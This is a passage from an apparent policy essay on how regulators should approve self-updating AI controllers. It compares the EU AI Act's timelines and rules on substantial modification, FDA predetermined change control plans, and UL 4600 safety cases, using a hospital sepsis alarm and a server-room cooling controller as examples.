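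Article 15 gives no numerical floor and no set of environments. A provider could therefore claim to comply without saying which changes the system can handle. Technical standards are meant to supply the detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites this delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties now apply from |
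|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as safety components in water or electricity supply | 2 December 2027 |
| Products already under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment moves machinery, including many industrial robots, to a separate regime with comparable safety requirements. It also drops the planned compulsory template for monitoring systems after release. The European Commission must instead publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

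High-risk systems already on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This exemption is poorly suited to controllers. A hospital alarm could become unreliable as the hospital's patients change, but it would remain exempt as long as its software stayed the same. Fixing the problem with a significant redesign would end the exemption, which gives the provider a reason to keep an outdated model in use.

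The Act normally requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules, after a substantial modification. But under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed this idea further for medical devices. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), it recommends that a plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each one. The guidance, first finalised in December 2024 and last revised in August 2025, doesn't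 require manufacturers to use such a plan.

For a sepsis alarm, a plan might allow yearly retraining on recent patients. It could require testing on the latest three months of data, a minimum accuracy at each hospital, and a return to the old version if the share of correct alerts fell below a limit. It should also explain how the manufacturer will correct for patients whom the old alarm helped.

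UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, calls for a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines this as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that it standardises the safety case, not the product. The latest edition listed by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, is the third, from March 2023.

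A safety case can help when conditions change, as in the server room that must stay below 27 °C. The claim is that the room never exceeds the limit. The argument is that the fallback takes effect within 11 minutes, and the evidence includes a measured maximum rise of 0.3 °C a minute. When the company installs denser servers, an engineer can see at once which evidence no longer holds. A certificate stating only that the controller is safe wouldn't show this.

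The quality of a safety case depends on the people who write and review it, since a neat argument can still omit an important hazard. According to the scope note reproduced by GlobalSpec, the requirements of UL 4600 are necessary but may not be sufficient. Companies may also need to combine it with other standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complementary, and older standards for vehicle electronics as insufficient for highly automated driving.

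### Approving a version or approving a procedure

A regulator can approve one fixed version of a controller and require a new application for each important change. Everyone then knows which software is in use, the test results apply to exactly that software, and investigators can rerun it after an accident. Days without a failure also accumulate as evidence about that version. If a company releases a new version every 30 days, each version can have at most 30 such days, too few to rule out a failure rate of about 10 per cent a day. Setting a tighter limit requires assuming that the versions are similar.

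A fixed approval can outlast the conditions that justified it. During the pandemic, hospitals were still using the original Epic model with its old weights. Behdin and colleagues would avoid this by letting suitable systems keep learning indefinitely. Expensive approval applications make the problem worse, since a manufacturer may put off an improvement it knows how to make.

If the regulator approves a procedure instead, the manufacturer can repair the controller sooner. The manufacturer also has to commit to its tests before it knows which version will need to pass them. But the regulator no longer sees each version, so much depends on how often a harmful version passes the tests. Suppose every update has a 2 per cent chance of being harmful and passing. With an update every two weeks, the chance of at least one such version in a year is 41 per cent. Reusing test data makes this more likely,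 because developers gradually learn what passes. The plan should therefore require fresh data for every update and a quick way to restore the previous version.

A procedure also covers only the changes that someone foresaw. Yearly retraining would not have helped a hospital in March 2020. Its alarm would have needed new data and perhaps a new definition of what to detect, and the manufacturer might have had to apply for approval during the emergency.

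For a sepsis alarm, I would expect a predetermined plan with infrequent updates to work better than either a permanent version or constant learning.

Patients and treatments change too much for one version of a model to be kept permanently, but diagnoses arrive too slowly to check a model that changes every day. The two approaches also overlap, because the FDA's plans can produce a series of fixed versions, each of which must pass its tests before release.

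Both approaches still treat a change in the software as the main reason for a new review. An approval could also list the conditions it depends on, such as the mix of patients, the fastest possible temperature rise or the range of river flows. If monitoring showed that one of these conditions no longer held, the operator would have to test the controller again, even if nobody had changed its code.
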